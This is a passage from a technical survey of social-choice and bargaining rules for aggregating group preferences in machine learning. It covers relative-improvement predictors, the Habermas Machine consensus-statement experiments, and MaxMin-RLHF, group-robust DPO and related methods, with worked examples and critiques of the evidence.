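Han and colleagues also compare the rules by the axioms they satisfy. The table covers two groups and assumes that a group can always accept a worse outcome, down to the baseline. "Weakly" means that the rule may select a predictor even when another would help one group without harming the other.

| Rule | Scale invariant | Pareto optimal | Independent of irrelevant alternatives | Monotone when ideals stay fixed |
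|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative improvement | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nash | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal gains (egalitarian) | No | Weakly | Yes | Yes |
| Equal regrets | No | Weakly | No | Yes |

Three entries differ from Han and colleagues' table, which lists equal gains as failing independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity, and equal regrets as failing monotonicity. Equal gains is independent of irrelevant alternatives because removing other options can't change which equal gain is the largest. For monotonicity, their table lists both rules as satisfying other forms that cover the case of fixed ideals. Relative improvement is still the only rule in the table that is scale invariant, Pareto optimal and monotone.

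The two "weakly" entries make no difference when the loss is strictly convex, as it is in ordinary linear regression with no redundant features.

Nash's rule can leave a group worse off when developers switch to a richer class of models. Suppose the available predictors give two groups gains of (100, 0), (0, 100) or (75, 75), and developers can also mix them. Nash's rule selects (75, 75), which has the highest product of gains, 5,625. Now suppose a richer class adds a predictor with gains of (100, 70). Each group's maximum possible gain is still 100, and for any gain to the first group, the second can get at least as much as before. But the new predictor's gains have a product of 7,000, so Nash's rule selects it, and the second group's gain drops from 75 to 70. Equalizing the groups' gains relative to their maximums would give both about 77.

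Monotonicity, which Han and colleagues describe as a guarantee that richer model classes benefit all groups, guarantees this only if the ideals stay fixed. A richer class usually improves them. Suppose the only alternative to the baseline gives both groups a gain of 10, and a richer class adds a predictor with gains of (0, 30). The second group's ideal gain rises from 10 to 30. Equal relative improvement now gives each group 60% of its ideal gain, or 6 and 18, so the first group's gain falls by 4 because the second group's ideal rose.

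### Three or more groups

Nash's rule extends to any number of parties without losing its axioms, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does not. *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (Roth, 1979) proved this with an example that also applies to predictors. Suppose one predictor gives groups 2 and 3 their full potential and group 1 nothing, while another gives groups 1 and 3 their full potential and group 2 nothing. In any mixture of these predictors and the baseline, group 3's share is the sum of the other two groups' shares. All three shares can be equal only at zero, so a rule that requires equal shares selects the baseline, even though every group could gain.

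Maximizing the smallest fraction avoids this. An even mixture of the two predictors gives 50%, 50% and 100%. However, the max-min rule would rank this outcome equal to one that gave all three groups 50%. The lexicographic refinement, or leximin, breaks such ties by first maximizing the smallest fraction, then the second smallest among the outcomes that remain, and so on. The resulting outcome is Pareto optimal and unique.

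Leximin doesn't restore full monotonicity, because no rule for three or more parties can be Pareto optimal, symmetric and monotone. Suppose new predictors let the groups get any fractions that add up to at most 200%, with none above 100%. This problem is symmetric, so a symmetric and Pareto optimal rule must give each group 67%. Group 3 had 100% before, as it would have under any Pareto optimal rule. It now loses a third of its improvement, although all the old options remain and no group's ideal has changed.

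Imai showed in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (1983) that leximin is the only rule that satisfies a modified set of axioms. In Han and colleagues' version, the new monotonicity axiom protects a group only if the outcomes the other groups could reach, ignoring that group, stay the same. The axiom doesn't protect group 3 in the example, because groups 1 and 2 could at first share only 100% between them and can later have 100% each. Rachmilevitch's argument for the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also fails with three or more parties, where no scale-invariant rule gives everyone at least the smaller of the egalitarian and equal-loss payoffs.

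Han and colleagues leave open how to compute leximin efficiently for many groups. If the loss is strictly convex, only one predictor achieves the largest minimum, so there are no ties to break. That predictor can still be hard to find, because a minimum over groups isn't smooth where two groups tie for worst. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) make the same point about a maximum over groups in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups*. Han and colleagues describe an iterative method that raises the weight of whichever group has the lowest relative improvement, and they report that its results agree with their exact solutions.

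### The no-harm guarantee

If the baseline is an allowed predictor, maximizing the smallest relative improvement never leaves a group worse off than the baseline. The baseline gives every group a relative improvement of zero, so the best achievable minimum can't be negative. If the baseline isn't allowed, the guarantee still holds as long as some allowed predictor improves on it for every group. Otherwise, every allowed predictor may leave at least one group worse off.

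The egalitarian rule protects groups by the same argument, and Nash's rule protects them because it is limited to outcomes where everyone gains. Minimax regret and group DRO lack this protection. The white workers in North Dakota are an example for minimax regret.

The guarantee's value depends on the baseline. A group could do better than under a constant guess and still do much worse than under the model already in use. Han and colleagues nevertheless advise against using a model that is already a compromise between the groups as the baseline. They argue that the gap would no longer measure how predictable a group is, and that a group satisfied with the existing model would have no reason to bargain. The second argument is weak because the groups never accept or reject anything. Kıbrıs distinguishes bargaining rules that describe what negotiators will do from rules for what an arbitrator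 should recommend, and a developer who chooses a predictor is in the arbitrator's position.

The guarantee also refers to true risks, which developers have to estimate from data. Han and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting shortfall in the smallest relative improvement. The bound is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smallest group's sample, and inversely proportional to the smallest gap. Relative improvement is calculated by dividing by the gap, so when a group has little to gain, a small error in its estimated risk becomes a large error in its relative improvement. The method is therefore least reliable when one gap is tiny and the others are much larger, which is also when it differs most from minimax regret.

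Estimating the ideals requires training a separate model for each group. Minimax regret also requires this step, and *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) reports that a method without it ran nearly twice as fast on CelebA. The ideals can also be misleading. Agarwal and Zhang give an example in which group DRO strikes an arguably better balance than minimax regret, and suggest that this can happen when the groups' best predictors differ greatly because of overfitting.

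The income results all come from linear regression with at most four features. Han and colleagues suggest using relative improvement to evaluate language models across benchmarks, but they did not test it on reward models or large neural networks. Their theory doesn't readily extend to such networks, because a neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters and their convergence proof requires a class of models simple enough that the models' risks on the sample stay close to their true risks.

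## Combining individual people's reward models to find statements a group accepts

A welfare function can also combine predictions of how much individual people would approve of a text. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) used one to help small groups find common ground on political questions, such as whether to lower the speed limit. They then asked group members how much they agreed with the resulting statements.

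The members of a group, usually four or five people, each write an opinion of up to 200 words on a question. A fine-tuned version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, uses the question and opinions to draft 16 candidate statements. A reward model then takes one member's opinion and one candidate and predicts a numerical score for how much that member would agree with the candidate. The same reward model is used for everyone, so its predictions for a candidate differ between members only because their opinions differ. A welfare function combines each candidate's scores into a single number, and the group sees the candidate with the highest number.

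The welfare function is from the same family as FairGrad's formula but uses predicted approval instead of a task's progress. Adjusting its one parameter, α, likewise shifts it from the average score through Nash welfare to the lowest score. Since the function only ranks finished drafts, changing α doesn't require retraining either model.

The study involved 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 groups. Bakker and colleagues used 2,922 questions and kept 602 of them for testing. Participants rated each statement's quality and their agreement with it on separate seven-point scales, with agreement running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The quality ratings determined which statements the drafting model trained on, and the agreement ratings trained the reward model. Everyone rated each statement twice, and Bakker and colleagues excluded the roughly one third of participants whose two sets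 of ratings were too inconsistent.

### What the groups preferred

The main tests ranked candidates by their average score. Groups preferred the top-ranked statements to those from the original Chinchilla more than 70% of the time, whether or not its prompt included worked examples. Much of this advantage came from fine-tuning. The full system had a smaller advantage over the fine-tuned model without the ranking step, about the same as its 59% win rate over a smaller version with 1.4 billion parameters.

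About half the questions divided the group at the start. On these questions, every member at least somewhat agreed with the full system's statement 41% of the time, compared with 32% without the ranking step.

Participants also rated the opinions of the other people in their group. They preferred their favourite machine-written statement to their favourite of these opinions 65% of the time. The opinions were fairly easy to beat, because people had written them to express their own views and not to win over the group.

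A statement could also score well just by being sensible and well written. To test this, Bakker and colleagues left out one or two of a group's five opinions when generating some of the statements, without telling the group. The people whose opinions were left out agreed less with the result, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated its quality about the same. The statements therefore reflected the views of particular members.

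### Average, product or worst-off

Changing the welfare function had no reliable effect. In a separate experiment, Bakker and colleagues selected statements by the average score, by Nash welfare and by the lowest score, then evaluated participants' actual ratings by all three measures. None of the selection methods had the expected advantage on its own measure. Selecting by the lowest score didn't raise the lowest rating, and the only significant difference was in the opposite direction, as statements selected by the average had a higher lowest rating. With nine comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

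They say the rules tend to favour the same statements because selecting by the average already raises the lowest rating. In an example from their appendix, four people considered whether to ban smoking in the home, and only the third wanted a ban. The table shows their answers converted to numbers from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Ratings | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban smoking in public places but not at home (full system) | 5, 7, 3, 7 | 5.5 | 735 | 3 |
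| Ban it in homes with children (no ranking step) | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 4.0 | 192 | 2 |
| Ban it in the home (prompted model) | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 3.5 | 108 | 2 |

The first statement is best by every measure, although the third member still disagrees with it.

Prediction errors may also have hidden a difference between the rules. Errors partly cancel out in an average, but the lowest score depends on a single prediction.

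*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found something similar with voting rules. When all the simulated jurors held values from the same century, every voting rule selected the same response in seven of nine cases. The choice of rule may matter more when the jurors come from different centuries.

### Whether a shared scale makes approval comparable

Bakker and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that preferences are "cardinal and comparable", meaning that the size of one person's score can be compared with another's. They have more reason to assume this than a developer who trains a separate reward model for each group, because all their participants used the same seven labels and a single model predicts everyone's approval.

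Bakker and colleagues trained the reward model to predict which of two statements a person preferred, not the ratings themselves. To do this, they converted each person's ratings into pairs of statements and dropped pairs whose ratings were one point or less apart. A pair rated 7 and 1 counts the same as a pair rated 5 and 3. As with any reward learned from comparisons, adding a constant to all the model's scores for one person on a question doesn't change the predicted choices.

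Suppose the model gives statement X a score of 1 for Ann and 2 for Ben, and gives statement Y a score of 2 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. X has the higher sum, product and minimum. If we add 2 to both of Ben's scores, he still prefers X and X still has the higher sum, but Y now has the higher product and minimum.

Using one network for everybody probably keeps these constants similar for people with similar opinions, though the training objective doesn't require it. Any variation would harm the product and max-min rules more than the averaging rule, which could be another reason those two rules brought no benefit.

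Training on the ratings directly would largely solve this problem, because "neutral" is in the same place on everyone's scale. It would also provide a natural disagreement point. If publishing no statement counts as neutral, Nash's bargaining solution would rule out all three statements about smoking, since each leaves somebody below 4.

Even then, the same rating could mean different things from different people. Two people may feel equally strongly, but if one uses 1 and 7 while the other uses 3 and 5, the first has three times as much influence on the average. The scale's fixed ends limit this imbalance but don't remove it. The ratings also measure agreement rather than how much each person has at stake. A smoker and a non-smoker could both strongly agree with a statement about smoking at home, although a ban would affect the smoker far more.

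The evidence that people liked the full system's statements depends less on ratings being comparable between people than the welfare function does. Bakker and colleagues confirmed the result with a regression that treats the rating labels as ordered categories, without assuming equal steps between them, and allows for some participants giving higher ratings than others.

### The Habermas Machine

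Many of the same researchers later switched from adding up scores to voting. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes their system, the Habermas Machine. It still drafts candidate statements and predicts each member's approval, but it uses the predictions only to rank the statements for each member. A voting rule called the Schulze method then combines the rankings.

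The Schulze method compares candidate statements two at a time. A candidate that would beat each of the others in a majority vote wins. If the majorities go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its weakest victory. Adding near-copies of a statement doesn't split its support, which is useful when one model writes all the candidates.

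The group members rank several of the statements themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members vote again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one of them, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals. Their statements were shorter, but participants still agreed more with the machine's after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length.

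The discussions also changed people's minds. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of group members on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after groups used the Habermas Machine, but didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Groups also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so mediation itself may matter more than who does it.

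Agreement was similar in a further trial with 200 people selected to represent the UK population. None of these experiments isolates the effect of switching from scores to rankings, because the systems also differ in other ways.

### What rankings gain and lose

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues call it a "questionable assumption" that one person's strength of preference can be weighed directly against another's. Rankings avoid this assumption because shifting or rescaling Ben's scores leaves his ranking the same. With rankings, participants also can't gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike a statement.

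Rankings don't prevent every kind of manipulation. The Habermas Machine predicts each person's ranking from their written opinion, so a participant could still misrepresent their views to influence both the drafts and the vote. Prediction errors can also be unfair. Tessler and colleagues warn that the model may be less accurate for people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English, and their votes would then count for statements they don't prefer.

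The main drawback of rankings is that they don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose five people would rate statement A at 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1, and all five would rate statement B at 5. A majority vote selects A by three to two, but the average, product and lowest rating are all higher for B, which everyone accepts. Rankings also don't show whether a person finds any of the statements acceptable, so they provide no disagreement point.

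The voting rule therefore doesn't guarantee that a minority influences the statement, but the critiques seem to help. Tessler and colleagues used a numerical representation of the texts to estimate how much each side's opinions influenced the statements. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those written after the critiques. People's opinions still moved toward the majority more often than away from it.

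*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) returns to numerical utilities. It measures a person's utility by how probable a statement is according to a language model prompted with that person's opinion. One of their methods chooses a lottery over statements that maximizes the product of everyone's expected utilities. If two of five people value only statement X and the other three value only Y, the lottery selects X with probability 40%, the value of p that maximizes p²(1 − p)³. A majority vote would always select Y. Blair and Larson prove that no subgroup could do better with its proportional share of the probability, which is two fifths for the two people in this example.

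When the group needs a single statement, the method instead builds one piece by piece, searching for the text that is most probable for the worst-off person. The measure is perplexity, which is lower for more probable statements. In three scenarios from the Habermas Machine's data, the worst-off person's perplexity averaged 2.9 with the best search method and 15.7 with the Habermas Machine. This comparison favours the search, which optimizes the measure used to judge it. No one rated the new statements, and 42 people's ratings of other statements correlated only fairly weakly with the model's probabilities.

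### Criticism and further evidence

Some critics object to the goal of consensus rather than the aggregation rule. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe (2025) that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be structured to aim for consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the values the system's designers built into it. Tessler and colleagues respond to this kind of concern by saying that common ground can include a clear statement of what people still disagree about, but they acknowledge that optimizing for approval in much larger groups could produce short, bland statements.

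Voting also can't correct a slant that all the candidate statements share. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models how a biased AI system's influence can grow as people exchange opinions through it. In the 200-person trial, Tessler and colleagues found no significant relationship between the statements' slant and the direction opinions moved.

No independent team appears to have repeated the Habermas Machine experiments with people. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports better discussions in a randomized experiment with 391 small groups, but its chatbot helped participants reflect beforehand rather than writing statements for them. People may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated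 it, although the survey did not show them what such a system produces.

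## MaxMin-RLHF: training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, build a welfare function into training, whereas Bakker and colleagues used one to choose among finished statements without changing the model that wrote them. They fit a separate reward model to each group of users, then train a single language model to raise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. This is the max-min rule, with each group's average reward as its utility.

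### How pooled comparisons average the groups

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons. Suppose group u supplies a share η_u of them and prefers answer A to answer B with probability p_u. In the pooled data, A wins with probability

p = η₁p₁ + η₂p₂ + …,

and Chakraborty and colleagues show that the best-fitting reward model reproduces this average. A group's weight is its share of the comparisons, so its influence depends on how many answers its members label as well as on how many members it has.

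For example, suppose one group supplies 80% of the comparisons and prefers answer A to answer B 90% of the time, while the other supplies 20% and prefers A 20% of the time. The pooled preference for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%, so the reward model scores A higher than B by 1.15. A model fitted to the smaller group alone would score A lower than B by 1.39. Training on the pooled reward therefore pushes the language model toward A, although the smaller group usually prefers B.

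With more than two answers, no set of rewards may reproduce every averaged preference. The best fit recovers only the Borda ranking described by Halpern and colleagues.

### What the impossibility theorem shows

Chakraborty and colleagues measure the harm to a group by its alignment gap. They take the reward, minus the KL penalty, that the group would get from a language model trained only for it, and subtract what it gets from the model trained on pooled data. Their theorem gives a lower bound:

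alignment gap ≥ λε(1 − η) / (64τ²LD²).

Here η is the group's share of the comparisons, ε measures how unusual its preferences are, and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. With two groups and one pair of answers, ε is the difference between the groups' choice probabilities, which is 0.7 in the example. The constants λ, L and D depend on the reward model's features and on how improbable the language model's answers can be. The bound is larger for smaller groups and for groups with more unusual preferences.

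The proof starts from the pooled preference, which differs from the group's own by ε(1 − η), or 0.56 in the example. The rate at which a Bradley-Terry probability changes with the reward parameters is bounded, so the pooled parameters must differ from the group's by at least some minimum amount. Different rewards lead to different optimal policies, and because of the KL penalty, any departure from the group's optimal policy lowers the value of the group's objective.

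In the proof, the gap grows with the square of the distance between the parameters, but the published bound leaves out the square. The factor ε(1 − η) should also be squared, which lowers it from 0.56 to 0.31 in the example. The gap still grows as the group gets smaller or more unusual.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, rewards that are linear in fixed features, Bradley-Terry preferences, and a language model that gives no answer a probability close to zero. It also assumes that one group stands out as the most unusual.

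"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. The theorem compares the shared model with one tailored to a single group, and no shared model can be ideal for two groups that want different things. A model trained with MaxMin-RLHF also has an alignment gap for at least one of them. The theorem shows that pooling disadvantages unusual groups, but it doesn't show that the max-min rule reduces that disadvantage.

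### Sorting users into groups

MaxMin-RLHF needs a reward model for each group, but developers often don't know which users belong together. Chakraborty and colleagues sort them with a version of expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between guessing hidden categories and refitting a model to each one. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with that many reward models. The procedure then repeats two steps:

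1. For each user, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to all of that user's choices. Assign the user to the reward model with the largest product.
2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons from its assigned users.

If one model gives a user's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the products are 0.336 and 0.27, so the user goes to the first model's group. The procedure stops when the groups stop changing.

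The language model then trains on the objective

maximize minᵤ E[rᵤ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In each round, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward under the current policy and picks the group with the lowest. It then updates the policy to raise that group's reward, and the other groups' rewards don't affect the update. The update uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy can change at once.

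### The original experiments

In their small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. A simulated majority supplied 80% of the preference data and favored positive reviews, while a minority supplied the rest and favored short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write very positive reviews but did not learn to keep them short. With MaxMin-RLHF, its reviews were both positive and short. This was a fairly easy test, because the two preferences hardly conflict.

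The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the users. Each of three datasets had two groups of users with opposite instructions. For example, one group was told to prefer answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other to prefer answers that only a PhD student in the field could. Each group had 40 users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. After four rounds, the sorting procedure had put every user in the right group.

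A single reward model did badly when one group supplied most of the data. The table gives its accuracy at predicting each group's choices on the first dataset.

| Ratio of users | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

At every uneven ratio, the reward model scored below 0.5 for the minority, which is worse than random guessing. Most of the decline occurred between the 1:1 and 2:1 ratios.

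Chakraborty and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's preferences. The table gives the win rates for the two groups in each dataset, with the minority group second.

| Training | Simple / expert | Concise / detailed | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
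| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

These win rates come from only 50 prompts. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points in each direction. MaxMin-RLHF's 60.0% is compatible with anything from 46% to 74%. Its lead of 15 points over the 10:1 model for the expert group is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two win rates are independent. Using the same prompts for both models may make the comparison somewhat more precise. (Some of the figures, such as 57.5%, can't come from a single judgment on each of 50 prompts, so the exact counts are unclear.)

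The minority did at least 10 points better with MaxMin-RLHF than with the 10:1 model on all three datasets, and that consistency is more convincing than any single figure. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting their group reward models to equal numbers of users from each group, so the 1:1 model is the fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF beat it in all six comparisons, though by less than 3 points in five of them. Much of its apparent advantage over the 10:1 model may therefore come from balanced data.

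### How constants and units decide who is worst off

MaxMin-RLHF has no disagreement point. It compares the groups' raw rewards, although the preference data used to fit a Bradley-Terry model don't determine the rewards' zero point. Chakraborty and colleagues don't describe any step that centres the rewards or puts them on a common scale.

For example, suppose a model gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise. Group 1 gets a reward of 1 from A and 0 from B, and group 2 gets the reverse. Their average rewards are p and 1 − p. Ignoring the KL penalty, the max-min rule selects p = 0.5.

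Adding 0.5 to both of group 1's rewards doesn't change any predicted choice, but group 1 now looks better off. The rule sets p + 0.5 equal to 1 − p, which gives p = 0.25. If the added constant is 1 or more, group 2 always looks worse off and gets its favourite answer every time.

Scaling up a group's rewards also changes the outcome. If group 2's original rewards are three times as large, the rule balances p against 3(1 − p) and selects p = 0.75, so group 2 gets its favourite answer half as often as before. Larger fitted rewards can mean that a group's members agree more, so the rule can give a group its favourite answer less often because its members agree. If a group's average reward is negative, scaling it up instead makes the group look worse off.

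Using the reference model as the disagreement point would remove the arbitrary constants and turn MaxMin-RLHF into the egalitarian bargaining rule. This would require only one extra estimate per group. The result would still depend on the units of each group's reward, unless developers also divided each group's gain by its maximum possible gain, as Han and colleagues do for predictors.

Another option is to compare regrets. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes MinMax-DPO, which sorts users into groups and minimizes the largest group regret. As with minimax regret for predictors, adding a constant to a group's reward doesn't change its regret, but rescaling the reward does.

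### Switching, the number of groups and extreme groups

Training on only one group at a time can make the policy swing back and forth. In the original example, suppose p is 0.55 and each update moves it by 0.1. Group 2 is worse off, so the update lowers p to 0.45. Group 1 is then worse off, so the next update raises p back to 0.55. Smaller updates make the swings smaller. When two groups are nearly equal, errors in the estimated rewards can also change which group is selected for training.

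Another problem with the sorting procedure is that the developer has to choose the number of groups. Chakraborty and colleagues knew there were two because they had created the groups themselves. If the chosen number is too low, the procedure merges groups and averages their preferences, which the method is supposed to avoid. If it's too high, each reward model has less data, and a badly fitted one could dominate training by making its group look worst off.

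Real users may also be harder to sort than simulated ones who all follow one of two instructions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that a related method, EM-DPO, has no guarantees and can identify types of user only under additional assumptions. Chidambaram and colleagues, as summarized in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), argue that choices between two answers may not be enough to tell systematically different groups apart, and suggest asking for richer feedback, such as a choice among three.

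Even when the groups are correctly identified and their rewards are comparable, a group that is hard to please can determine the result. Suppose one model gives three groups average rewards of 5, 5 and 1.0, and another gives them 2, 2 and 1.1. The max-min rule selects the second model, so the third group's gain of 0.1 outweighs a loss of 3 for each of the others. The product rule selects the first model, because its rewards multiply to 25 and the second model's to 4.4. Neither rule depends on the size of the third group.

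Some people see this priority for the worst off as the point of an egalitarian rule. That priority is harder to defend when the group's low reward comes from an arbitrary constant or a poorly fitted reward model.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the max-min idea to DPO. They calculate the DPO loss separately for each group and minimize the largest one. (The method's abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.)

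This avoids one of MaxMin-RLHF's problems. The DPO loss contains only differences between rewards, so constants cancel.

However, a high loss doesn't always mean that the model serves a group badly. If a group's members split 60 to 40 on every pair, no model can get the group's loss below 0.67, which is barely under DPO's starting value of 0.69. A group that splits 90 to 10 can reach 0.33. The method will therefore keep concentrating on the divided group even after that group's loss can't fall any further. Group DRO has the same weakness.

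Ramesh and colleagues replace hard switching with gradual reweighting. Each group has a weight, and after each training example the weight of that example's group grows in proportion to

exp(η × loss × N/N_g),

where η is now a step size, N is the total number of examples and N_g is the number from the group. The algorithm rescales the weights to sum to 1, then updates the model with the example's gradient multiplied by its group's weight. A group with a high cumulative loss gains influence, while the others keep some. The factor N/N_g makes up for sampling small groups less often.

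They prove that, for convex losses, the average of the parameters over T steps has a worst-group loss within a constant times 1/√T of the best possible. The result applies when only the last layer of a language model is trained, but not when the whole network is trained, because the loss is then no longer convex.

Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name or description to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers. This removes most of the conflict between groups that MaxMin-RLHF addresses. They show that, without limits on the policy, the ideal policy is the same with or without the max-min rule, because each group can have its own best answers. The rule matters when the model or the data is too limited to learn every group's preferences well.

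They tested this on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 examples per country. They trained Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, to prefer each country's most popular answer to a randomly chosen alternative. This removed disagreement within countries from the labels. Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower worst-country loss and higher worst-country accuracy than ordinary training. It gave more weight to the two countries whose answers the model had predicted worst at the start. Both versions used a squared loss in place of DPO's logistic loss.

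In simulations, the method also beat a simpler correction that only gives small groups' examples more weight. Its advantage was largest when the groups differed both in size and in how hard their preferences were to learn. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little advantage when the groups are balanced and equally difficult. They propose a setting that trades worst-group performance for average performance, but leave open how to choose it.

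### Smaller minorities

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) calls MaxMin-RLHF the de facto approach to fairness between groups with different preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it only as one of several alternatives to standard RLHF, some of which are not yet settled practice.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the effect of reducing the minority's share of the data. MaxMin-RLHF fits each reward model only to its own group's comparisons, so a small group's reward model has little training data. Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, trains one layer of the reward model on all groups' data and learns only a small set of weights for each group. It then applies the same max-min rule.

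The experiments used two tasks and assumed that each user's group was known. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, and the minority wanted mostly positive sentiment with some brevity. For school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, both groups cared somewhat about correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score.

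| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On reviews, MaxMin-RLHF's score fell steadily as the minority shrank, and sharing a layer helped at every minority size. On mathematics, sharing a layer helped when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but hurt at 15% and 20%. MaxMin-RLHF did worse on mathematics with 5% minority data than with 1%, so chance differences between training runs may be large.

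When Mukherjee and colleagues replaced the learned rewards with the true scores, the same max-min rule gave the minority 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. The shortfall therefore comes mainly from the learned rewards rather than the rule. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute it to scarce data, but separately learned rewards also lack the fixed scale that the true scores share, so some of the shortfall could come from picking the wrong group as worst off.

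The MaxMin-RLHF theory doesn't address this problem. Its estimate of how much data it takes to identify the worst-off group relies on a lemma that this group is always the one whose ideal policy has the most varied answers. The lemma can't be true of arbitrary learned rewards, because adding a constant to a group's reward can change whether the group is worst off without changing its ideal policy.

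### Taking the minimum question by question

Two later comparisons use rewards on a common scale. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a version of Gemma-2B to predict survey answers in many countries. Each country's reward measures how closely the model's prediction matches that country's answers, as estimated by a separate model. They compared training on the average reward, the lowest, the highest, and an adaptive combination that favours countries with low past rewards.

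Training on the lowest reward didn't reliably help the worst-off country. When the task was to rank the possible answers and the reward was a position-weighted match with each country's ranking, the worst-off country scored 0.44 after training on the lowest reward and 0.47 after training on the average reward. The average score across countries was also lower after training on the lowest reward, 0.53 compared with 0.58. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that countries' answers in this survey may be relatively easy to reconcile.

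*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) extended the comparison to three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters and added a survey of demographic groups in the United States. On the international survey, its adaptive method, also called APPA, gave the worst-off country a higher score than training on the lowest reward did, for all three models and both tasks. The American results were mixed. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked answers, training on the lowest reward gave the worst-off group a slightly higher score (0.294, compared with 0.285 for APPA) but a much lower average (0.434, compared with 0.499). When Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, predicted the distribution of answers, training on the lowest reward gave a higher average than APPA did.

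These results are weaker evidence against MaxMin-RLHF than they seem, because Srewa and colleagues take the minimum separately for each question. MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over all prompts and then finds the lowest average. Suppose one model gives two groups rewards of 1 and 0.4 on one question and 0.4 and 1 on another, so each group averages 0.7. A second model gives both groups 0.5 on both questions. Taking the minimum for each question favours the second model, by 0.5 to 0.4, although both groups do better on average with the first.

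## Nash welfare over separately learned party rewards

Nash welfare is a compromise between averaging the groups' rewards and training only for the worst-off group. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) learn a separate reward for each party from comparisons, then choose the single policy with the highest Nash welfare. They released the first version in March 2024, around the same time as MaxMin-RLHF, and have since revised it extensively. The work is mainly theoretical. They bound how much welfare a policy can lose because of limited data, and their experiments are small simulations without a language model.

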